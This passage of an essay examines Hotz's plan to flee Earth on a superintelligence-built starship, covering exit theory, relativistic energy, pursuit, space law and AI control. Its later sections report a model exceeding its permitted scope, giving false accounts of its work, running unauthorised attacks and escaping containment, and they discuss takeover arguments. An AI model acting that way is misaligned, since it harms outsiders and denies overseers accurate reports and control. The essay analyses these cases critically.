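Hotz's own values also raise a problem. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that difficulty is real only if nobody could remove it by turning a knob, as when someone is lost in the woods. He contrasted this with the young traveller in *Into the Wild*, who wanted to explore in the 1990s, when maps already covered everything, and so went without one. The traveller died with a way out about a mile from his camp, and Hotz did not think that leaving the map behind had made him an explorer.

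A superintelligence running a ship could remove almost any hardship, so any that remained would be there by choice. It would feed the passenger and keep them safe, as the keepers do for the tiger. Hotz could answer that he would have chosen this zoo himself, which does make a moral difference, but choosing it would not give him back the life in the wild that he accuses Americans of trading away.

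Company would also be a problem, at least for someone who travelled alone, because a passenger behind a shield would have only AI companions. Hotz described to Fridman an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager* in which a captain far from home creates a simulated lover, edits out his snoring, and then realises that such annoyances were part of what made a relationship worthwhile. Hotz expected people to learn this about AI companions too late.

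### Earlier plans to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for these ideas in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit can force managers to improve the organisation if they need the customers they are losing.

Leaving can also make things worse. Hirschman had seen Nigeria's railways lose business to lorries without improving. The shippers who cared most about good service were the most likely to complain effectively, but they had left, and the government covered the railways' losses. Hotz's departure would be similar. A government would hardly notice one missing taxpayer, and he would take with him the machine that might have given him influence at home.

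Larger departures can help those who stay. In 1989 thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary, and their flight encouraged protests in which crowds chanted that they were staying. Hirschman wrote in 1993 that exit and voice had strengthened each other there. But the people who stayed knew that others were leaving and why, and many of those who left were still in touch with home, whereas Hotz would cut off contact.

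In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a society based on exit, in which people may found any kind of community they like and anyone may leave one for another. A community that treats its members badly will lose them. Yarvin later proposed a harsher system, in which companies would run small states and residents would have no vote but could move away. Land took up Yarvin's ideas in "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) and also valued the freedom to leave far above a say in government. In all of these schemes, people move from one set of rules to another, and competition for residents is supposed to make rulers treat them well, whereas Hotz wants no ruler at all, even a good one.

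Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, came closer to Hotz's position in "The Education of a Libertarian", a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute. He wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and he wanted to escape from politics altogether. He considered escaping to the internet, outer space or the sea. He thought space offered a limitless frontier, but rockets had improved so little that he did not expect a libertarian future there before the second half of the century.

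Thiel therefore put money into the Seasteading Institute, founded in 2008 by Patri Friedman, Milton Friedman's grandson, and the engineer Wayne Gramlich. Friedman imagined floating homes whose owners could unhook them and join a different community. The institute signed a preliminary agreement with French Polynesia in 2017, but the government there dropped the project in 2018. In 2019 the Thai navy seized a small floating home that an American and his partner had placed off Phuket, and accused them of threatening Thailand's sovereignty. Hotz criticized seasteading over comfort and supplies, but states have also been an obstacle.

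Thiel later doubted that even space would be an escape. In 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that Elon Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a political project, because the American government and its AI would follow people there. Thiel's plans had people leave with ordinary technology and hope that nobody would bother them, whereas Hotz relies on having a machine that his pursuers lack.

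Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, had already combined superintelligence with leaving Earth. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a war that would kill billions, between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them because the machines might destroy humanity. The Cosmists might leave Earth before building their machines, whereas Hotz would build his on Earth and use it to leave. Leaving first is fairer to bystanders, because the riskiest work would take place far from people who never agreed to it. It may not satisfy the Terrans, because a machine built in space could come back.

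### A right that only one person can use

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. Many people can't afford to leave, but this doesn't make it wrong for others to emigrate. A libertarian can defend Hotz in the same way. His right to leave is a right not to be stopped, and everyone has that right, even if only he has a ship.

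This is a good reason to let him leave, but it does little to show that exit is an answer to tyranny. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to his government by staying, when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. If one person owns a superintelligence, everyone else is in the peasant's position. The owner's departure would free only the owner, and everyone else would remain under the same government.

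Hotz said that everyone should leave, which would remove the inequality. But everyone would then need a superintelligence, so the plan depends on the same wide distribution of AI that he recommends for people who stay. It also depends on billions of owners keeping control of their machines long enough to leave.

Children born on the ship would live under rules they had not chosen, with no other community to join and no way to hear about one. They would have less chance of leaving than almost anyone on Earth has now. A traveller who objects to living under other people's rule would owe these children a way back, or at least a shield they could switch off.

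Still, leaving seems better than what Hotz fears most, which is one person having the only superintelligence and ruling everyone else, like the farmer in his chicken farm story. An owner who left Earth would give up the chance to rule, and few people who have held great power have done that. But leaving looks less admirable if the owner could have stayed and shared the benefits without ruling anyone.

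### What does the leaver owe?

In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging graduates who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jews hoping to reach Israel, because it thought they owed it for their education. The charge could amount to several years' pay, and it caused outrage abroad because it made people pay to exercise a right to leave. The United States has a milder rule, which since 2008 has taxed many wealthy people who renounce their citizenship as if they had sold nearly everything they own the day before. A superintelligence would be hard to value for such a tax, and collecting the money would be even harder.

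Nozick denied that people owe anything merely because others have benefited them. He imagined neighbours who set up a loudspeaker system and each take a day to entertain the street. He argued that having enjoyed listening does not oblige you to give up a day when your turn comes. This seems right about benefits that nobody asked for. Hotz could add that he had paid for his chips and electricity.

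But the owner would also have put other people at risk by building and testing the machine near them without their consent. Nozick thought that people who impose serious risks on others may have to compensate them. Since the owner could ignore such a claim once he was beyond the reach of any court, he would have to pay whatever he owed before he left.

The most troubling question is whether the owner owes help to the people he leaves behind. The machine that built the ship could presumably also design medicines. Nozick thought that a researcher who invents a treatment for a disease and refuses to sell it except on his own terms wrongs nobody, because the patients are no worse off than if the researcher had never existed. On this view, the owner could take every cure with him without wronging anyone.

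In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Libertarians often reply that the law should not force the passer-by to help. They may be right about the law, but when Hotz told everyone to leave, he was saying what people should do, and letting a child drown to keep one's clothes clean is plainly wrong.

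The owner could help with very little effort. He could ask the machine for its best designs for vaccines and cancer drugs, post them online for anyone to use, and leave the next morning. Hotz might worry that governments would misuse anything he left behind. That would be a good reason not to give them a copy of the machine, but a much weaker reason to withhold a cancer drug.

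## Could the owner get away?

Two premises of the exit argument are mostly about engineering: that a superintelligence could build the ship, and that nobody could stop it or catch it. A superintelligence might find much better designs than human engineers have, but the same laws of physics would apply to it. We can therefore work out some of the costs without knowing the designs. (Whether the machine would obey its owner is a separate question.)

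### The energy bill

A moving ship's kinetic energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the ship's mass, v is its speed and c is the speed of light. At 90 percent of the speed of light, γ is 2.29, so each kilogram needs about 1.16 × 10^17 joules. A 1,000-tonne ship, a little over twice as heavy as the International Space Station, needs 1.16 × 10^23 joules. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's total energy supply in 2025 was just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10^20 joules. The ship would therefore need about 190 years of the world's energy supply at the 2025 rate.

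| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Time for the world to supply 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 4.5 × 10^14 J | 9 months |
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10^16 J | 23 years |
| 0.9c | 1.16 × 10^17 J | 190 years |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10^17 J | 910 years |

Most of this cost comes from Hotz wanting to travel as close to the speed of light as possible. A ship at 0.1c would be far cheaper, but it would take more than 40 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

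The table assumes that all the energy goes into the ship, whereas a rocket puts much of it into the exhaust. It also leaves out braking. A passenger who never stopped would have to live on what he had brought, so he would probably want to slow down at another star, and for that the ship must carry fuel. The fuel it will burn last adds to the mass that it has to slow down first, so the total grows very quickly:

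m₀ / m₁ = exp[(c/w) × artanh(v/c)]

where m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass afterwards and w is the effective speed of the exhaust.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates w for several engines that nobody has built. The estimate is 0.567c for an engine that burns antimatter and 0.084c for one that uses nuclear fusion. When it began to brake from 0.9c, our 1,000-tonne ship would have to weigh about 13,400 tonnes with the antimatter engine and 38 billion tonnes with the fusion engine.

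Even the antimatter ship, at 13,400 tonnes, would need 2,600 years of the world's energy use to reach 0.9c. Making the antimatter would take about 2,000 years' worth more, because there is no natural supply to mine. If the ship also had to carry the fuel for speeding up, it would weigh 180,000 tonnes at the start. A magnetic sail, which brakes by pushing against the thin gas and magnetic fields between the stars, might avoid much of this. Armstrong and Sandberg mention it but leave it out of their calculations to keep their estimates conservative.

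Dust is dangerous at these speeds. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a sturdy probe could survive an impact with the energy of a grenade. At 0.9c, a particle weighing seven billionths of a gram would have that much energy, and a one-milligram grain would have as much as 28 tonnes of TNT. The paper's probe has a frontal area of only one square centimetre, yet at 0.99c the plan still requires launching 40 to be confident that one reaches a distant galaxy. A ship ten metres wide would have nearly a million times the frontal area, and dust is much denser inside our galaxy than between galaxies. Hotz planned a shield behind the ship, but he would need one in front more urgently.

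### An acorn and a planet

Armstrong and Sandberg were asking why we see no aliens, not how anyone might escape Earth. They argued that the absence of aliens is harder to explain than it seems, because a civilisation not far ahead of ours could reach other galaxies as well as nearby stars.

To reduce the energy needed, they propose that each probe carry a "replicator" of only 30 grams, which would land on an asteroid and build more machines, including copies of itself, from the rock. They chose 30 grams partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design for a probe that would take 500 years to copy itself.

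A fixed launcher, such as a long row of electromagnets, gives the probe its speed, so it carries fuel only for braking. If the launcher wasted nothing, one probe would cost the following:

| Braking engine | Launch speed | Mass at launch | World energy supply needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 10 months |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 18 months |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 2 days |

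"Eternity in Six Hours" describes sending between about 230 million and 165 billion probes, depending on the engine. Launching them would take far more energy than Earth has, so the plan is to surround the Sun with a swarm of mirrors and collectors made from the planet Mercury.

The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. These would power mines and electric launchers that throw material into space, where other machines would turn it into solar collectors. The new collectors would beam power back to Mercury, which would speed up the mining. The calculation assumes that each batch takes five years to make and place, that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and that half the planet is usable. On those assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, and most of it would disappear in the last four. Six hours of power from the collectors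 would then be enough to launch two fusion probes at each of about 760 million galaxies.

All of this depends on machines that can do every job involved, including making more machines. It is a large assumption that human engineers could build them, and a smaller one that a superintelligence could. But this helps Hotz less than it might seem, because he is much heavier than a 30-gram probe and much more fragile.

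A launcher that accelerates its load at a rate a must have a length of

L = (γ − 1)c² / a

To accelerate a passenger to 0.9c at 1 g, the acceleration we feel from gravity on Earth, a launcher would have to be 1.25 light years long, more than a quarter of the way to the nearest star. At 10 g, which nobody could survive for long, it would still be about 8,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A fixed launcher could therefore work for a solid lump of machinery, but it would kill a passenger unless it were impossibly long.

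A laser could push the ship from a distance instead. To accelerate a 1,000-tonne ship at 1 g, the laser would need about 1.5 × 10^15 watts at the start, nearly 80 times humanity's rate of energy use, and more power as the ship sped away. It would also have to run for about nine months after departure, and anyone who seized it during that time could switch it off.

Leaving as data would take the least energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom representing ones and zeros, could hold roughly all the world's data and a record of the brain connections of everyone in Britain. If a computer could run a human mind from such a record, Hotz could travel in a five-kilogram probe, using as much energy as the world uses in two days. But unless the scan destroyed him, the original Hotz would still be on Earth and might not feel that he had escaped.

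### Building it in view of everyone

A single ship would require only part of Mercury. Suppose the owner spent ten years collecting the energy to accelerate a 1,000-tonne ship to 0.9c, with no fuel for braking. At the same efficiencies, with a third of the sunlight becoming usable power and half of that reaching the ship, he would need about 245,000 square kilometres of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. At the paper's average of nearly four kilograms per square metre, they would weigh about a billion tonnes. If he wanted an antimatter engine for braking, the collectors would cover more than the area of the European Union.

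No rocket company could lift a billion tonnes from Earth, so the owner would have to mine a planet or asteroids and have the machines build copies of themselves. Expanding one square kilometre of collectors to 245,000, about the area of Britain, would probably take more than ten years if each batch took five. A superintelligence might be faster, but it could hardly hide the work. The collectors would be warm, and infrared telescopes already find asteroids less than a kilometre across by the heat they give off.

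Other people would have good reason to worry about what they saw, because a machine that can send a ship to the stars can also destroy cities. One kilogram moving at 0.9c carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. Governments could not easily tell whether the owner meant to travel or attack, and he would have to satisfy them or hold them off for years before he left.

The owner could reduce the problem by travelling more slowly. At 0.1c, the same ten-year plan needs only about 1,000 square kilometres of collectors, a little less than the area of Hong Kong. This version of the exit argument is much more believable, but a slower ship is easier to catch.

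### Pursuit

Suppose the ship leaves at speed v, and a pursuer leaves a time T later at a higher speed u. If we ignore the time each takes to speed up, the pursuer catches the ship at a distance of

d = uvT / (u − v)

With speeds as fractions of c and T in years, the distance is in light years. If the ship travels at 0.9c and the pursuer leaves a year later at 0.99c, the pursuer catches it 9.9 light years from Earth, eleven years after the ship left. The passenger would have aged only 4.8 years, because time passes more slowly aboard a fast ship.

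The distance the owner could travel before being caught is proportional to his head start. Open-weight AI models were recently about four months behind the best closed ones. If rivals needed only that long to copy his machine and his ship, they would catch him after 3.3 light years, before he reached the nearest star. If nobody could follow for 50 years, he would get 495 light years away. Speed would help him too. At 0.99c, with a one-year head start on a pursuer travelling at 0.999c, he would get 110 light years.

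A pursuer that only wanted to destroy the ship would not need a crew or a way to slow down. A one-kilogram object moving at 0.99c would hit a ship fleeing at 0.9c with the energy of about 17 megatons of TNT, and launching it would take only as much energy as the world uses in eight hours. Building the launcher would be much harder, but if the owner had used one himself and left it intact, his pursuers could use it.

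A pursuer would also have to hit the owner's ship. If the ship turned by a tenth of a degree soon after departure, then nine light years later it would be off its original path by about 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The pursuer would have to see the ship to steer toward it, and a ship with its engines off would be very hard to see. I think a lead of decades would make capture unlikely, but with a lead of months, the outcome would depend on luck and the quality of the pursuer's telescopes.

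### Blocking messages from Earth

Physics gives Hotz some unexpected help with his wish to block all communication. After a time t on Earth's clocks, a ship with constant acceleration a has travelled

x = (c²/a) × [√(1 + (at/c)²) − 1]

By time t, light that left Earth at time s has travelled c(t − s). As t grows, the ship's lead over the light shrinks towards cs − c²/a. If s is larger than c/a, the lead never falls to zero, so the light never reaches the ship. At 1 g, c/a is about 0.97 years. Since nothing travels faster than light, no signal or pursuer that left Earth after roughly the first year could reach the ship while it kept accelerating.

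Hotz's protection lasts only while the engines run. Five years of acceleration, on the passenger's clock, would give 1,000 tonnes kinetic energy equal to about 13,000 years of the world's current energy supply, even before losses. Once the ship coasts, messages catch up. If it had coasted at 0.9c from the start, a message sent a year after departure would arrive nine years after it was sent. People would probably try hardest to persuade him to return in the first few months, and messages sent then would reach him even if the engines never stopped.

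So he would still want the shield. An ordinary sheet of metal would block radio and light, but it would also stop him from seeing whether anyone was following. He could have the machine look behind and tell him only what he needed to know. The machine would then receive everything Earth sent and decide how much of it reached him, which would leave him open to the kind of manipulation by a cleverer mind that he fears.

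### Who has authority over a ship in space?

Governments would have their best chance to stop the owner before he left Earth. The main agreement on space, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has more than 110 member countries, including all the major space powers.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. This helps a settler a little, since no government could lawfully annex the planet he chose. It also means no government could grant him title to the land, and most lawyers doubt that he could own it otherwise.

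Article VI makes each country responsible for what its private citizens and companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise those activities. Under Article VII, a country that launches an object, or lets someone launch from its territory, must pay for damage the object does to other countries or their people. Governments therefore have a financial reason to ask what a private ship is for.

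Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty is the most awkward for Hotz. The country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it and everyone aboard while they are in space or on another world. The treaty sets no maximum distance, so a ship registered in the United States would still be under American jurisdiction ten light years away. The mines on Mercury would come under Article XII, which opens installations on other worlds to visits by representatives of other member countries, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice.

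National laws put these duties into practice. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches from American territory and most launches by Americans elsewhere. It also reviews the cargo and can refuse permission to launch it if it would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy. A separate convention, in force since 1976, requires countries to register what they launch and report it to the United Nations.

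A small American company, Swarm Technologies, showed in 2018 how far such laws reach. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, had refused it permission to launch four satellites because they were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket anyway. The FCC could not bring them down, but Swarm wanted licences for the rest of its network, so it paid a $900,000 penalty and accepted closer supervision.

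The government could enforce the law against Swarm because the company had staff, money and plans on Earth. It could do the same to an owner who was still buying chips, hiring engineers and booking rockets. Once he had left for good, a court could seize whatever he had left behind, but somebody would have to catch him to enforce its other orders. He might also look for a country outside the treaty, or persuade a member to withdraw, which takes a year's notice under Article XVI. But few countries outside the treaty have a launch site, and their neighbours could still press them to stop him.

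### Data centres in orbit

Some companies already plan to move AI computing into orbit, though only a few hundred kilometres above the Earth. On 25 November 2026 the FCC conditionally approved Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the decision as part of "the era of super intelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040, or it could lose the authorisation. The company expects to start in 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

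Google announced its own research effort, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025 and launched a prototype with four AI chips on 1 October 2026. The prototype's solar panels produce about one kilowatt, less than many electric kettles use. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* reports that Google thinks large clusters could be practical around 2035 if launch prices fall from the current $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram to about $200. Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* notes that China put a computing satellite into orbit in September. The American start-up Starcloud plans to launch its second spacecraft in 2027.

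In its application, SpaceX described the network as a first step towards a civilisation that uses the Sun's full power, but it would be a very small step. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* puts each satellite's peak power at 250 kilowatts, so a million of them would produce up to 250 gigawatts. At full power, they would take about 15,000 years to supply the energy for Hotz's ship.

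Operating in orbit frees a company from some local planning rules and some environmental law. A satellite needs no planning permission from a county board, while American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. SpaceX argued in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the main American statute on environmental review does not apply to operations solely in space, and that the FAA and other agencies already review the launches. The FCC had taken a similar view by the time it approved the company's plan. According to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, the FCC declined to carry out a full environmental assessment because an October 2026 policy treats space activity as taking place outside American territory.

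In exchange, the company depends more on Washington. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the approval covers only backup radio links for controlling the satellites, and SpaceX must coordinate with federal agencies before using some of the frequencies. It must also file a final debris plan before putting any satellite above 600 kilometres, and every satellite in the sample layout it filed in March was above that height. For now, an American company needs separate permission to send even worn-out satellites away from Earth. SpaceX had asked to send some into orbit around the Sun instead of burning them up in the atmosphere, and the FCC refused for lack of evidence that this would meet its rules, RBC-Ukraine reports.

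Moving the chips to orbit would do little to avoid laws about AI itself. California's 2025 law puts duties on developers, wherever their computers are. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. SpaceX has offices, shareholders and customers on Earth, and the United States would keep jurisdiction over its satellites under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. These points are largely untested because only small prototypes are in orbit, but nothing in the treaty exempts computers in space.

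A limit on compute would be harder to enforce in orbit, because an inspector can't walk into a satellite and count the chips. But a network of satellites is difficult to hide. SpaceX publishes updated positions for its existing satellites about once an hour so that other operators can avoid them. The chips also have to come from factories on Earth, and replacements have to go up by rocket.

A company could look for a more lenient government, as many shipowners do when they register their vessels in Panama or Liberia. In its filing, SpaceX mentions satellite operators that "choose to license overseas". Article VI would make that government responsible for supervising the satellites, but a small country might lack the experts or the will to do it well. Larger countries could respond by refusing to launch the company's satellites, sell it chips or let it serve customers on their territory. This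 pressure would work until the company could make its own chips and rockets in space and no longer wanted customers on Earth.

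## Would leaving protect the owner or the people left behind?

A ship that nobody can catch protects its owner only if the machine that builds and runs it does what he wants. Hotz doubts that anyone can guarantee this. Near the end of their debate, Leahy said that if someone showed him how to make an AI that cared about people, he would congratulate them and happily go back to discussing accelerationism. Hotz replied that he would probably disagree that this was technically possible.

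### Would the machine build the ship?

This is why he plans to free his AI, lobby for its rights and hope for the best. He said that people who keep an AI in a box will end up with one that hates and kills them, but that he would be more like his AI's father, and children don't often kill their fathers.

But a freed AI might refuse to build the ship. Hotz could ask it as a friend, and it might agree. He could offer to pay it in chips or electricity, though a machine that can mine Mercury would soon have plenty of both. He could order it to build the ship, but he says giving AI orders is what gets people killed. So his escape depends on the machine's friendship, which he has no way to secure. He admitted to Leahy that he could not stop his AI if it decided betraying him was a good move.

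Hotz was calm about this because, he said, he could fend for himself and was ready to die on the day he couldn't. On a ship between the stars, he would be unable to fend for himself from the day he left.

The machine would also have to keep serving its owner for decades. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that it stops, the chance that it still serves him after ten years of building and forty years aboard is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require a yearly failure rate of about 0.1 percent. Real failures would probably not be spread so evenly, and ten years of good behavior on Earth would be weak evidence of loyalty if the machine was hiding its intentions, as Yudkowsky fears.

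Leahy thinks nobody will have a loyal superintelligence unless researchers first solve some very hard technical problems. He guessed that Hotz and a group of other clever people could solve them in about ten years, but said there was a deadline. If he is right, anyone who hopes to escape in a ship built by an AI has a selfish reason to support alignment research and to want it finished before that AI exists.

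Learning to control superintelligence would create a different danger. Leahy told Hotz that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than an uncontrolled one that killed everybody, because suffering on a huge scale would almost certainly require malice. If superintelligences reliably obey their owners, Hotz can leave Earth on his ship, but the people left behind must rely on other owners having as little interest in ruling them as he did.

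### How much control do developers have?

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

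According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could complete more complex tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. This is a problem for anyone who wants a starship, because the machine building it would have to push through obstacles for a decade on a project far too complicated for its owner to supervise.

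The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2 percent of runs in simulated security exercises, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

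The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a ChatGPT user would meet this behaviour. They may be more relevant to Hotz's plan, since he wants an AI that nobody restrains.

OpenAI has some control over its systems. On 20 September an internal research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and much other work with its most capable models. Catching the problem in 15 minutes is an achievement, but a man with a machine in his closet has no monitoring team,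 and a superintelligence could do a great deal in two and a half hours.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes a report in which OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had broken into Australia's public health insurance system and a German programming forum, and had posted users' images on photo-sharing sites in more than 50 cases. OpenAI still plans to build on the same base model and train it to behave better.

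In most of these cases the agents harmed outsiders, apparently because they pursued a task too aggressively. A machine with the same fault might well build Hotz his ship, but take whatever it needed from his neighbours. Its false reports would be a greater danger to Hotz himself, because he could not inspect the ship and might discover a defect only when he was light years from help. These systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, so their failures do not prove that one would disobey. But developers cannot yet reliably keep them within limits, and the exit argument requires developers to control something far more capable.

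Elon Musk, who owns both a rocket company and an AI company, told employees of Cursor, a software company he had bought, that AI will eventually become impossible for humans to control, according to Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială”*. He wants his own company to build technology that controls AI automatically, and to do it before its rivals. But it would still be uncertain whether that technology would obey.

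### Could someone else's machine follow?

People without a superintelligence might also want to leave Earth, to escape one that belongs to someone else or to no one. Musk has long presented a settlement on Mars as insurance against disaster on Earth, and in 2012 he explained this to Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

The best source for the conversation between Musk and Hassabis is *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk that quotes Hassabis directly about the visit. Musk said that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of us. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then put $5 million into DeepMind,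 partly to monitor the company.

The better-known version comes from a New York Times history of OpenAI, quoted by Gizmodo, in which Hassabis said Musk's plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Isaacson's account doesn't mention the machines following people. Hassabis may well have said it, but it is safer to treat the remark as the newspaper's paraphrase than as his exact words.

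Mars is a refuge from an asteroid or a pandemic on Earth because neither can follow people across space. An AI could, and it might not need a rocket, because it could attack the computers that run the settlement's air and water by radio. A signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are. Hotz's shield is meant to stop this kind of attack, but a settlement that still needs spare parts and software from Earth can hardly cut itself off.

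Musk hopes that in about 30 years he will have delivered everything a Mars settlement needs to support itself, according to Minval Politika's *Маск предсказал мир, в котором роботов будет в десять раз больше*. He says this would greatly extend the life of both biological and digital minds. If a hostile superintelligence arrives in ten years, the settlement will still be about twenty years from supporting itself.

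An AI might have a good reason to pursue people who had left, even if they wanted nothing more to do with Earth, because they could build a rival superintelligence. Hotz would be a more urgent target because he would already have one. How far he got would depend on his head start. Promising to be harmless would not help him much if nobody on Earth could check that he was.

Musk kept pursuing Mars after 2012, and in 2023 he told Isaacson that AI had made getting there "far more pressing". He founded xAI at about the same time, hoping that an AI designed to seek the truth would preserve humanity because we are an interesting part of the universe. So he too was relying partly on the AI to treat humans well. Thiel says Musk later stopped seeing Mars as a political refuge.

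### Would a superintelligence spare the Earth?

Some accelerationists think the people left behind would be safe because space is so big that a superintelligence could take its energy and materials from the rest of the solar system and would have no use for our small planet. Hotz gave Leahy a personal version of this argument, saying that his AI would have no reason to kill him because he did not compete with it for resources.

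Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He begins by working out how much sunlight we would be asking for. The Sun shines equally in every direction, so at the Earth's distance d its light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. The fraction it intercepts is therefore

f = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

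If R is 6.37 million metres and d is 150 billion metres, f is about 4.5 × 10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion.

If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a gap for ordinary sunlight to keep plants on Earth alive, because the collectors would give off their waste heat as infrared radiation, which plants can't use. Leaving the gap would mean giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send you the money unless he has some reason to want to. Similarly, the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would lose very little by sparing the Earth, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so.

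People who think we could pay for our sunlight often appeal to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs less labour than Sylvania to make either hot dogs or buns. If each makes 30 of both for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, the hours fall to 25 and 45.

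The law compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia invades. Trade would protect us only if what we made with the Earth's sunlight were worth more to a superintelligence than anything it could make with that sunlight itself. Yudkowsky thinks that would be very surprising.

The weakest step in his argument is the assumption that a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. He points out that companies train AI on harder and harder problems, which makes it more tenacious. He cites o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that found another way to get the answer when a fault made one of its security tests impossible to complete as intended. GPT-6.1 Astra's reluctance to stop at obstacles fits the same pattern. But o1 was working on a limited task, and persisting at such a task is different from wanting unlimited energy.

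Yudkowsky answers that it takes only one ambitious AI. A company whose AI was content with a single solar panel would regard it as a failure and build a more ambitious one, and so would its competitors. This argument is persuasive as long as many companies are still building AIs, but less so if the first superintelligence is contented and stops anyone from making a second.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, accept that size alone will not save us but think Yudkowsky's conclusion is too confident. They have argued that a very slight concern for humans might be enough. A superintelligence willing to devote a billionth of its resources to keeping people alive could leave the gap using less than half of that. A system that learned from an enormous amount of human writing could plausibly have some slight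 concern for us, because much of that writing is by people who care at least a little about those weaker than themselves.

Yudkowsky's essay contains a partial answer. If Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts. There are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on, so any particular cause would almost certainly miss out. This argument rules out relying on random generosity, but it is weaker against the idea that training might leave an AI with some concern for people in particular, since most of its training is about people.

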